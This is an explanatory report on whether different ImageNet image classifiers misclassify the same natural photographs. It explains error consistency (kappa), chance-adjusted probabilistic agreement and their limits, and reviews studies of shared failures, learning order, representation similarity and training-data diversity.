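# Do different image classifiers fail on the same natural photographs?

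## The question, the test sets and the measures of agreement

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "lighthouse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. Researchers usually rank classifiers by accuracy, the share of test pictures classified correctly. Accuracy measures how often a classifier fails but not on which pictures, so two classifiers with equal accuracy may fail on the same photographs, on entirely different ones, or on some mixture.

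*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers labelled photographs of swimming alligators "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Suppose two classifiers are each correct on 80 test photographs in 100, and the first labels such an alligator "cliff". If the second answers "alligator", the photograph evidently holds enough information for a correct answer. The error then comes from the first classifier's design, its training pictures or luck during training, and checking the second classifier's answer would have caught it. If the second also answers "cliff", the two errors are likely to have a common cause. Both classifiers may have learned from photographs in which alligators lie on grass and rough grey surfaces belong to rock, or their shared learning method may put too much weight on texture. With a less obvious subject, the label could also be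 wrong and both classifiers right. If the second answers "fox squirrel", both are wrong but for different reasons, as might happen when a picture is hard to make out.

One photograph is not enough to decide between these explanations, so the evidence comes from thousands of natural images (ordinary photographs that nobody has altered to cause an error). It depends on how the images were collected and labelled, and on a measure of overlap that allows for classifiers failing on the same image by chance.

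### ImageNet and the sets built after it

Most of the measurements use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its construction. The organisers chose 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with no class a subcategory of another. They found candidate photographs by entering the class names, with synonyms and translations, into image search engines. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each photograph contained the object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class. The organisers withheld the labels for a separate test set, so most researchers report results on the validation set instead.

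Each photograph has one label. The workers were told to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects, so a photograph labelled "nail" may well show a hammer too, and the answer "hammer" counts as an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 wrong annotations, but they were checking whether the named object was present, so a photograph that passed could still have a second defensible answer.

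Classifiers are usually scored by top-1 accuracy. A classifier assigns a number to every class and outputs the class with the highest number. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which that output matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and only requires the label to be among the five classes with the highest numbers. Training starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Repeating the training with only the seed changed produces a different network, usually with nearly the same accuracy.

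Accuracy scores reveal little about how many photographs two classifiers both get wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured top-1 accuracy on the validation set at 78.3% for ResNet-152 and 78.0% for Inception-v3, two networks with different architectures. ResNet-152 therefore missed about 10,850 photographs and Inception-v3 about 11,000. The two networks could share no failures, or as many as about 10,850. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 2,390 of the same photographs by chance.

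Results on the validation set alone could reflect peculiarities of those 50,000 photographs, so researchers have built further test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure to make ImageNet-V2. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs taken in controlled settings. ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of photographs that a network had already misclassified. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which uses images other than photographs of real objects. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C often appear alongside these sets.

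| Test set | Contents and origin | Natural photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 photographs from image search, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, checked by paid workers | Yes |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new Flickr photographs from a repeat of the original procedure | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs that paid workers took at home, with random background, viewpoint and rotation; 313 classes, 113 shared with ImageNet | Yes, though posed |
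| ImageNet-A | 7,500 web photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, kept because ResNet-50 networks failed on them | Yes, but selected for failure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions in 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, sculptures | No |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings of objects from the ImageNet classes | No |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with simulated noise, blur, weather or JPEG compression | No, altered by software |

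ImageNet-R is a borderline case. A snapshot of a plush toy is an unaltered photograph, and nobody made these pictures to fool a network. But the annotators of the original ImageNet had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and ImageNet-R deliberately reverses that rule. A classifier may fail on it only because the training photographs contained hardly any cartoons. Results on the last three sets therefore bear on natural photographs indirectly, and a shared failure on them should not count as evidence about ordinary pictures without further argument.

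In ObjectNet, the identity of each object was known before it was photographed, which matters for deciding where a shared failure comes from. A worker picked a household object from a list, carried it to one of four kinds of room, turned it to one of 50 orientations and photographed it from one of three viewpoints, guided by an animated outline on the phone. ImageNet's labels instead rest on people looking at finished photographs. Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. They told the people who checked the pictures to be permissive, so as not to favour images that are easy for humans. A photograph in ObjectNet can therefore be hard for a person to recognise and still have the right label, whereas a candidate for ImageNet that puzzled the people labelling it would probably have been dropped.

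### Disagreement and error consistency

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of images on which two classifiers predict different classes. It needs no labels, but accuracy limits it. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of photographs, however different their internal workings, while two with 50% accuracy can disagree on all of them. A falling disagreement rate between successive generations of networks could therefore reflect rising accuracy alone.

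Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure with a correction for this, which they called error consistency and used to compare networks with people. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between two human raters. Only right and wrong enter into it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies, and let c_obs be the observed share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. Two classifiers whose errors fell independently would both be right on a share p₁·p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the agreement to expect by chance is

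c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest excess that perfect agreement would give:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose the two classifiers have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75, and are both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. Then c_exp = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and κ = 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. These figures also imply that both classifiers are right on 70% of the photographs and both are wrong on 15%, while only the first is right on 10% and only the second on 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 5% of the photographs, a third of the actual share.

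A κ of 0 means that two classifiers fail on the same images as often as expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative κ means that they share fewer failures than expected by chance. Accurate classifiers cannot have a κ far below 0. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy that never fail on the same image still agree on 80% of images, against 82% expected by chance, which gives a κ of −0.11. For such classifiers, a κ near 0 is therefore already close to the lowest possible value.

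At the upper end the trouble comes from unequal accuracies. Consider a classifier at 95% and another at 70%, and suppose that every failure of the better one is also a failure of the weaker one, the greatest overlap possible. Both are then right on 70% of the photographs and both wrong on 5%. Agreement is 0.75, c_exp is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68, and κ comes to 0.07/0.32, only 0.22. In general, if e₁ is the smaller error rate and e₂ the larger, complete nesting gives

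κ_max = 2·e₁(1 − e₂) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2·e₁·e₂)

The cap on κ can be low for real pairs of networks. Recht and colleagues measured validation-set accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, and 82.9% for the best network of 2018. By the formula, κ between these two cannot exceed 0.42, whereas the cap is 0.99 for the near-equal pair above, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3. A low κ between an old network and a new one is therefore weak evidence that they fail on different photographs. In such cases, the share of the better classifier's failures that the weaker one also makes is a more direct measure. In the nested example, this share is 100%.

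Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give confidence intervals for κ and describe its limiting cases. If one classifier is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other, and if both are perfect, it is 0/0 and therefore undefined. They conclude that κ is easy to interpret only when the two accuracies are well matched, and advise experimenters to aim for accuracies of about 75% and stay below 90%. On many natural test sets, strong networks now make too few errors to fall in that range.

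### What difficulty alone produces

Even when two classifiers have matched accuracies, a high κ does not prove that they use similar strategies. Geirhos and colleagues interpret values above zero as a sign of similar strategies, but they also state that similar errors are necessary for similar strategies, not sufficient. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which return identical lists by different methods. Classifiers with different strategies may also fail on the same photographs because some photographs are harder than others for almost any method.

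The size of this effect follows from a short calculation made for this report, not taken from the cited papers. Let ε be the error rate of an image, meaning the share of training runs that misclassify it, and let m be the mean of ε over the test set, which is also the average error of a run. Suppose that two runs err independently on any given image, each with probability ε, so that they share only the difficulty of the image.

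On that image both are wrong with probability ε² and both right with probability (1 − ε)². Averaging the sum of these over all images gives

c_obs = 1 − 2m + 2m² + 2·Var(ε)

where Var(ε) is the variance of the error rate from image to image. Both runs have accuracy 1 − m, so the chance term is c_exp = (1 − m)² + m² = 1 − 2m + 2m². The excess over chance is 2·Var(ε), the denominator 1 − c_exp is 2m(1 − m), and therefore

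κ = Var(ε) / (m(1 − m))

Suppose that 70% of the images have ε = 0 (no run misses them), 20% have ε = 0.5 (each run has an even chance of missing them), and 10% have ε = 1 (every run misses them). The mean error is 0.20. The mean of ε² is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, and κ = 0.11/0.16, about 0.69. Between two runs, three quarters of one run's failures (0.15/0.20) recur in the other, even though their outcomes on each image are independent.

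Nothing in the derivation requires the two runs to come from the same recipe. Two quite different algorithms would also reach 0.69 if small, dark or half-hidden objects gave both of them the same trouble to the same degree. When the error rates differ between the two, with averages m₁ and m₂, the variance gives way to a covariance:

κ = 2·Cov(ε₁, ε₂) / (m₁ + m₂ − 2·m₁·m₂)

The κ between two architectures reflects how far the same images are hard for both. It should be compared with the κ between two runs of a single architecture, because even networks that differ only in their seed will not reach 1 unless every image is certain to be classified correctly or certain to be misclassified. A κ of 0.6 between architectures is close to this baseline if repeated runs of each reach 0.65, but well below it if they reach 0.95.

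An error consistency (κ) of zero does not necessarily imply different strategies, although Geirhos and colleagues write that it does. If every photograph had the same error rate of 0.20, two runs of the same program would have a κ of exactly zero. Difficulty varies much more than this in real test sets, so the objection is mostly theoretical, but it shows that κ depends on the spread of difficulty in a test set as much as on any property of the classifiers. Removing all but the hard photographs from a test set will change κ even if the networks stay the same.

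Copied responses and differences in image difficulty can produce the same κ, and a single pair of classifiers cannot distinguish them. Klein and colleagues prove that if a second classifier copies the first one's response with some probability and otherwise responds at random with the same accuracy, κ equals the copying probability. Interpreting κ this way would imply that the two runs above copied 69% of their responses, although by construction they copied none. Many runs can distinguish the two processes because they reveal ε for each image. If errors depend only on difficulty, 70% of the photographs in the example never cause an error in any run, whereas random errors outside the copied responses would eventually occur on every photograph.

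The calculation also does not explain why an image has a high ε. A blurred subject, a wrong label, a gap in the training photographs and a bias of the learning algorithm can each raise ε to 1, and κ is the same in each case. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

### The same photograph or the same mistake

Under κ, two classifiers that label the alligator "cliff" and "fox squirrel" count as agreeing, because both are wrong. This is fine for finding out whether a second classifier would have given the correct answer, since the particular wrong label doesn't matter. But it discards evidence about why the classifiers fail, because two classifiers are unlikely to choose the same one of 999 wrong classes by chance.

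Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that takes into account which answers the models give. They illustrate the defect of κ with two models that are always wrong in different ways. They give the pair's κ as 1, but the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A valid example is two classifiers that are right on the same half of the images and return different wrong classes on the other half. Their κ is 1, although their disagreement rate is 50%.

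The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or κ_p, keeps the form of κ and replaces both ingredients. Goel and colleagues developed it for language models that take multiple-choice tests, and an appendix adapts it to classification. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would name the same class if each drew its answer at random according to its own output probabilities: for each image, multiply the two probabilities for every class, add up the products, and average over images. For chance agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct class, and let C be the number of classes. Independent models would then coincide at the rate

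p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(C − 1)

The division by C − 1 assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong classes. If only the final outputs are available, each predicted class receives probability 1, and observed agreement is one minus the disagreement rate. With two classes, a photograph has only one wrong class, so κ_p on final outputs reduces to κ.

The earlier example, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75 and shared failures on 15% of the photographs, shows how much the distinction can matter. Assume 1,000 classes and use final outputs only:

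| Shared failures with the same wrong class | Disagreement rate | κ | κ_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (15% of photographs) | 15% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Two thirds (10%) | 20% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| None | 30% | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Using probabilities also avoids making two nearly identical models look opposed just because their top classes differ. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that assigns 0.49 and 0.51 to two classes and another that assigns 0.51 and 0.49. But κ_p can be zero even for identical models. If two models both give 0.8 to the correct one of two classes on every image, observed agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and chance agreement is also 0.68, so κ_p is zero. This happens because κ_p measures agreement between answers drawn at random from each model's probabilities, and models this uncertain would often draw different answers. When confidence is low, κ_p is therefore not a reliable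 test of whether two networks compute the same thing.

The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly over the classes is the weaker part for photographs. A classifier that misses a Norwich terrier is far more likely to return "Norfolk terrier" than "candle", whatever its design or training. In the worked example, suppose that each jointly missed photograph had just two plausible wrong classes, equally likely for both classifiers. They would then choose the same wrong class on half of the shared failures by chance, and κ_p would be 0.44 with no common cause beyond hard pictures and similar-looking classes. Goel and colleagues mention the option of replacing the even spread with the rate at which each model returns each class, but their standard version keeps the even spread. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of some further common cause when it is an odd one, as when two separately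 trained networks both label an alligator a cliff.

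## Agreement among networks trained on the same images

Published ImageNet networks share far more failures than they would if their errors were independent. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 of these networks, including AlexNet and ResNet, DenseNet, VGG and Inception models, on the 50,000 validation photographs. Across all 2,145 pairs, both networks were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected from independent errors at the same accuracies. At the mean accuracy of 75.6%, the observed agreement amounts to a κ of about 0.6, and roughly 70% of one network's failures recur in the other.

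All 66 networks were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. If every photograph were equally hard and errors were independent, the chance that all 66 would be right on a given photograph would be about one in a hundred million.

The pattern also appears on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Mania and colleagues randomly chose 20 networks from an automated architecture search. The networks' mean accuracy was 96.8%, and pairs were right or wrong together on 97.5% of the images. This raw agreement is much higher than on ImageNet, but chance alone would produce 93.8% at this accuracy, and κ is again about 0.6.

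### Why shared failures protect a test set

Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why the ImageNet validation set has stayed useful after years of reuse. Researchers test many networks on the same photographs and keep those that score well. Some of these networks may score well because they happen to suit those photographs, and would do worse on new ones. The standard bound on this risk adds up each network's probability of getting a misleading score. The sum is close to the true risk only if the misleading scores occur on different samples of photographs. When networks are similar, a sample that happens to be easy for one is easy for the others too, so the sum counts the same samples repeatedly and overstates the risk.

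If networks with 75.6% accuracy are tested on 50,000 photographs, the standard guarantee allows up to 257,397 of them, with at least a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value. Using the observed agreement of 0.85 raises that limit about fourfold. Both limits assume that researchers choose the networks without looking at earlier test results, but in practice researchers do look at them. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for this case, but it requires all the networks that the researchers might have tried to be similar, which is hard to check.

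Accuracy can still rise when networks agree this often. Two networks that are both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points, if one of them is right on all the rest.

### Changing one factor at a time

The 66 networks differ in many ways at once, and their designers borrowed from each other, so the comparison cannot isolate what makes them agree. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, ran a controlled version. They trained a base network, the 18-layer ResNet-18, for 90 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training photographs). They then trained further networks, each with a specified change:

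| Factor | Change from the base network |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Five other random seeds |
| Data order | Five other random orders |
| Hardware randomness | Five runs that allowed small unpredictable differences in the graphics card's arithmetic |
| Learning rate (size of the weight adjustments) | Five values from 0.148 to 0.152 instead of 0.1 |
| Optimiser (rule for adjusting the weights) | Nesterov momentum instead of plain gradient descent |
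| Batch size (photographs per adjustment) | 128 instead of 256 |
| Training time | One or ten extra epochs |
| Architecture | DenseNet-121 |
| Amount of data | Half of the training photographs |
| Combination | DenseNet-121 with a new seed, data order, optimiser and learning rate |

They also trained two networks on separate halves of the training photographs and compared these with each other.

In every case κ was about 0.7. At the average accuracy of 69%, one network fails on about four fifths of the images that the other fails on. Changing the architecture gave basically the same κ as hardware randomness alone. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 are therefore about as similar in their errors as repeated runs of one recipe, which also reach only about 0.7. The result held when Meding and colleagues used VGG-11 or DenseNet-121 as the base network.

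Some of these changes are very small. Meding and colleagues kept the learning rates in a narrow range so that accuracy would stay level, and Nesterov momentum is closely related to the method it replaced. The two halves of the training set are random samples from one collection, so they share the same photographic habits and labelling rules. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training choices hardly affect which photographs a network misclassifies, but it covers only a small part of the possible designs.

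Meding and colleagues then counted how many of 13 such networks classified each photograph correctly. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs, all were wrong on 14.3%, and they were split on the remaining 37.5%. An average network misses 31% of the photographs, so nearly half of its failures are on photographs that all the others miss too.

For comparison, they plotted the binomial distribution, which would be expected if the networks erred independently and all photographs were equally hard. Most photographs would then be classified correctly by about eight to ten of the 13 networks. All 13 would be right on about 400 photographs (0.8%), compared with the 24,100 observed. Probably none of the 50,000 photographs would be missed by all 13, but 7,150 were.

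The binomial curve assumes that the networks make independent errors and that all photographs are equally difficult. Very unequal difficulty would also produce two peaks, even if errors were independent. Meding and colleagues tried milder forms of unequal difficulty, with many easy photographs and gradually fewer hard ones, but these did not fit the observed counts either. Only a U-shaped distribution, with most photographs either very easy or very hard, came close. They call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty.

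The same pattern appears with images that aren't photographs. Meding and colleagues built 100 classes of pure pixel noise that differed only in strength. Neighbouring classes were easy to tell apart when the noise was weak and nearly identical when it was strong, and the counts again clustered at the two extremes. Evidently, the pattern can arise just because some classes overlap much more than others.

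### Eleven dissimilar networks

To see whether the pattern extends beyond close relatives of ResNet-18, Meding and colleagues picked eleven models for their differences:

- SimCLR, which learns from pictures without labels, and SWSL, which learns partly from unlabelled ones
- a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a sequence of patches
- the recurrent CORnet-RT, the very deep ResNet-152, the highly compressed SqueezeNet and the high-resolution HRNet
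- BagNet-33, which relies on small local features of the picture
- a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes computed to cause errors), and another trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures
- CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text

In this analysis, a photograph counted as "trivial" if at least ten of the eleven models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten misclassified it. Trivial photographs made up 46.0% of the validation set and impossible ones 11.5%.

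These shares are almost the same as the 48.2% and 14.3% for the ResNet-18 variants, but the looser rule inflates them. If all photographs were equally hard, independent models with the same average accuracy, 69%, would put about 10% of them in the trivial group under this rule, compared with 0.8% under the strict rule for 13 networks. Strict unanimity among the eleven must therefore be rarer than the published shares, and the variety of designs did reduce agreement somewhat. Still, the impossible group contained 5,750 photographs, whereas independent models would put only about three there. CLIP and SWSL also learned from pictures outside ImageNet, so identical training photographs cannot fully explain the agreement.

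"Impossible" is too strong a word, because whether a photograph goes unsolved depends on which models are tested. Only 4.7% of the photographs went unsolved in Mania and colleagues' larger and more accurate pool of models.

### Removing the easiest and hardest photographs

Meding and colleagues considered two explanations for the high agreement. The photographs might be so easy or so hard that differences between networks could not appear, or the networks might agree on photographs of any difficulty. To test this, they removed the trivial and impossible photographs from the validation set and recalculated κ without retraining the networks. It fell steeply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that some networks make independent decisions, and that the trivial and impossible photographs had masked this.

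The problem is that the networks' own answers determined which photographs to remove. The strict rule removes only photographs that all the networks got right or all got wrong, so every pair loses agreements but no disagreements. With only two networks, the remaining photographs would all be ones that one network got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, κ would then be −1, whatever had caused their original agreement.

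With 13 networks the effect is milder, and its size can be calculated from the published figures. If two networks each have 69% accuracy and their κ is 0.7, one is right and the other wrong on 12.8% of all photographs. All of these photographs are in the middle group, which makes up 37.5% of the total, so the two networks are both right or both wrong on 66% of that group. Their accuracy there is 56%, which gives a chance agreement of 51% and a κ of 0.31. For a pair with an original κ of 0.6, the κ within the group would be 0.08. For equally accurate pairs, the new κ depends only on the original κ and the sizes of the groups, so the drop is not a separate test of why the networks agreed.

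Meding and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that the removal does not trivially cause the low values, because κ compares two networks at a time and any two could still agree on the photographs that remain. This is correct for a particular pair. If the 13 networks formed two groups with identical answers within each group, κ within a group would stay at 1. But across all pairs, the agreement before removal and the number of photographs removed determine the average agreement afterwards. A stronger design would select the photographs with one set of networks and measure κ on another.

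The experiment does show that using the full validation set makes the differences between pairs of networks look smaller. In the calculation above, removing the unanimous photographs widened a gap of 0.1 in κ to more than 0.2. A benchmark made of in-between photographs, which Meding and colleagues recommend, would therefore separate networks better, whatever the cause of their agreement.

κ is harder to interpret for the eleven dissimilar models because their accuracies differ. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be, and removing unanimous photographs widens the difference. Suppose that two networks have accuracies of 76% and 60%, and that we remove 57.5% of the photographs, made up of 46% that both classify correctly and 11.5% that both misclassify. Their accuracies on the rest are 71% and 33%, and the highest possible κ falls from 0.64 to 0.34. A low κ in the reduced set may therefore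 partly reflect the networks' difference in accuracy.

Some evidence also suggests that the networks' errors are not fully independent on the harder photographs. For one of their bounds, Mania and colleagues used a simplified model in which every network classifies a common set of easy photographs correctly and errors on the rest are independent. To match the observed accuracy and agreement, about 65% of the photographs would have to be easy, and each network would have to miss 69% of the others. κ would then be 0.59 on the whole set and exactly 0 on the harder photographs. Under this model, all 66 networks would practically never miss the same photograph, but they did so on 4.7% of the photographs. Mania and colleagues accept that real networks do not err independently outside the easy set.

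### What people can tell about the hard photographs

People can often predict which photographs networks will misclassify. Meding and colleagues showed nine observers 149 pairs of photographs, each with one that all the networks had classified correctly and one that all had misclassified, and asked which would be easier for a network. The observers chose correctly in 81% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. Two observers knew nothing about research on such networks.

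This is evidence against the idea that shared failures come only from some hidden quirk of neural networks, since people would see no sign of such a quirk. The test was easy, though, because it used only the two extremes. It doesn't show whether people could predict errors on the middle group, where networks differ.

In a follow-up, eight observers described 300 photographs, 100 each from the trivial, in-between and impossible groups. Meding and colleagues left out photographs with known label errors and compared the descriptions with the networks' average accuracy:

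| Observers' judgement | Average accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|
| The photograph has a clear main category | 64% |
| It may have one | 44% |
| It has none | 37% |
| The presentation is normal | 61% |
| The presentation is slightly unusual | 55% |
| The presentation is very unusual | 34% |

Accuracy also fell as the number of object categories in the picture rose (correlation −0.37). Clutter can make the labelled object hard to recognise, but it can also make a second answer defensible, and these averages don't separate the two effects. Odd viewpoints and positions are better evidence that the picture itself is difficult. Meding and colleagues say none of the factors they examined fully explains the three groups.

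The proportions of trivial and impossible photographs also varied with their subject. About 60% of bird photographs were trivial and fewer than 5% were impossible. In the broad group of implements, containers and miscellaneous objects, 20% were trivial and 10% were impossible.

### A shared order of learning

Networks also learn to classify photographs in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks, 22 AlexNets and 6 DenseNets on ImageNet and tracked which photographs each one classified correctly as training went on. At the start, the answers were random. Within a few epochs, the photographs split into a large group that every ResNet-50 misclassified and a small group that every ResNet-50 classified correctly. Further training moved photographs from the large group to the small one, and at any moment relatively few were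 classified correctly by only some of the ResNet-50s. If the networks had learned independently, most photographs would instead have been classified correctly by a similar share of the networks, and that share would have risen slowly with training.

Hacohen and colleagues gave each photograph an accessibility score, which is how often networks of one architecture classified it correctly, averaged over all networks and training epochs. Photographs that the networks learn early score high. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%.

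If networks learn photographs in a shared order, that would explain much of the overlap in their failures. Two networks that learn photographs in nearly the same order and reach the same final accuracy have learned nearly the same photographs, so both fail on the ones that come last. The trained networks also often give the same wrong answer. Hacohen and colleagues measured how many of the 27 ResNet-50 networks gave the most common answer to each photograph, right or wrong, and found far more agreement than independent networks would show.

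Hacohen and colleagues split a training set at random and trained separate networks on each part. The networks still learned a shared set of test pictures in almost the same order. Networks restricted to linear operations also showed the two peaks, so the peaks do not depend on the more complex functions that ordinary networks can compute.

When the labels on real photographs of small mammals were shuffled, the networks still memorised the false labels perfectly, but each learned them in its own order. Since the pictures had not changed, visual properties such as blur or darkness cannot determine the order by themselves. A shared order seems to require a real relation between picture and label that a network can learn.

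The agreement also disappeared on some artificial data, including striped patches whose classes differed in colour and orientation. Neural networks therefore do not share a learning order on every task.

Not every learning algorithm learns real photographs in the same order as the networks. AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding simple rules one after another. On CIFAR-10, the order in which it learned pictures had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order when it used raw pixels, and 0.05 when it used features computed by an Inception-v3 network, although these features made it much more accurate. This is the best evidence here that the learning algorithm itself affects the order. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm affects which pictures a classifier still gets wrong after training, because the networks also learned most of the pictures that AdaBoost learned.

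### Agreement inside the networks

Networks can reach the same answers by different methods, so researchers also compare representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute internally for each picture. When they summarise similarity across a whole set of pictures in one score, the score clearly depends on architecture. In *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), transformers resemble each other, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet and DenseNet) resemble each other less closely, and similarity between the two families is consistently lower. Such a score cannot show which pictures the two families represent differently.

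Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, developed a score for how similarly networks represent a single picture. Two networks' representations cannot be compared directly, because one may be a rotated version of the other. The method treats each network's representations of the same pictures as a cloud of points, rotates every cloud to fit a common average, recalculates the average and repeats until the average settles. A picture's score is the average similarity of its points across all pairs of networks. Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet validation photographs and tested them on the other 5,000.

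Convolutional networks differed from one another in how they represented certain photographs, and transformers differed among themselves on largely the same ones. The scores also correlated strongly between networks trained with and without labels, and between large and small networks. Networks with random weights gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern comes from learning and not from the pictures or the architecture alone. The networks' representations agreed more for photographs that were typical of their class and for those that more networks gave the same label, right or wrong.

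Saha and colleagues found no significant link between their scores and how memorable, nameable or recognisable people find a picture. This null result is weak evidence, although it seems to conflict with the 81% success rate of Meding and colleagues' observers. The human ratings came from a different collection, with 1,854 kinds of object, and Saha and colleagues applied the rotations fitted on ImageNet to it. In their own checks, the scores became unreliable for categories missing from the fitting set, and many of the 1,854 kinds have no counterpart among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

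In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between models without using rotations. For each picture, they found the 50 most similar ImageNet training photographs according to one model and counted how many were also among the nearest 50 in other models. They then trained a small network to predict this overlap from a single model's representation. Across six models, including CLIP, the self-supervised DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels, predicted and measured overlap correlated at 0.70 to 0.77. One model's representation therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in how much the others agree with it about a picture, even though the models had different training data and objectives.

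## Networks trained on different data or with different objectives

A network still fails on most of the same photographs when its seed, learning rate or architecture is changed. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) investigated how much training has to differ from the usual method before a network fails on different ones. They suspected that earlier comparisons had found so much agreement because almost all accurate networks had learned from ImageNet labels or similar ones. By 2021 there were competitive alternatives, notably CLIP and ALIGN, which learn to match web pictures with their captions.

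### Degrees of difference from one ResNet-50

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained or collected 82 models and compared them with a standard ResNet-50. They grouped the models by whether they differed from it in starting weights, training settings ("hyperparameters"), architecture, training objective ("framework") or training data. The main comparison uses only the 50 models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain much of the result.

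Their measure is error inconsistency, the share of photographs that exactly one of two networks classifies correctly. If d is this share and p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies, then

κ = 1 − d / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

The κ values below come from this formula, with 76.5% as the base network's accuracy. The last column is the accuracy of the two networks' averaged outputs.

| Difference from the base ResNet-50 | Models | Error inconsistency | κ | Combined accuracy |
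|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective, with the same photographs | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 | 77.9–78.4% |
| More labelled photographs (ImageNet-21k) | 1 | 12.5% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| Web pictures with captions (CLIP, ALIGN) | 3 | 16.9–23.0% | 0.37–0.54 | 80.4–83.4% |

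Architecture matters a little more here than in Meding and colleagues' experiment, where it made no visible difference. But the 17 architectures include more unusual designs, and some also used their own training settings. A vision transformer has the lowest κ among them.

The base network shares the fewest failures with ALIGN, which was trained on captioned web pictures. About 83% of the base network's failures recur when it is retrained from new starting weights, 73% recur in the vision transformer, and 53% recur in ALIGN. ALIGN's overlap with the base network is still more than twice the 25% expected if their errors were independent, so many photographs are hard for both.

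### What the "dataset" category mixes together

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues group the last two rows of the table under "datasets" and conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge. That category has only four models in the main comparison, and three of them differ from the base network in data, objective and scale at once. The fourth, the transformer ViT-S/16, was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the usual ImageNet. Its κ of 0.65 is well within the range for differences in architecture, so adding labelled photographs from the same source did not noticeably change the errors.

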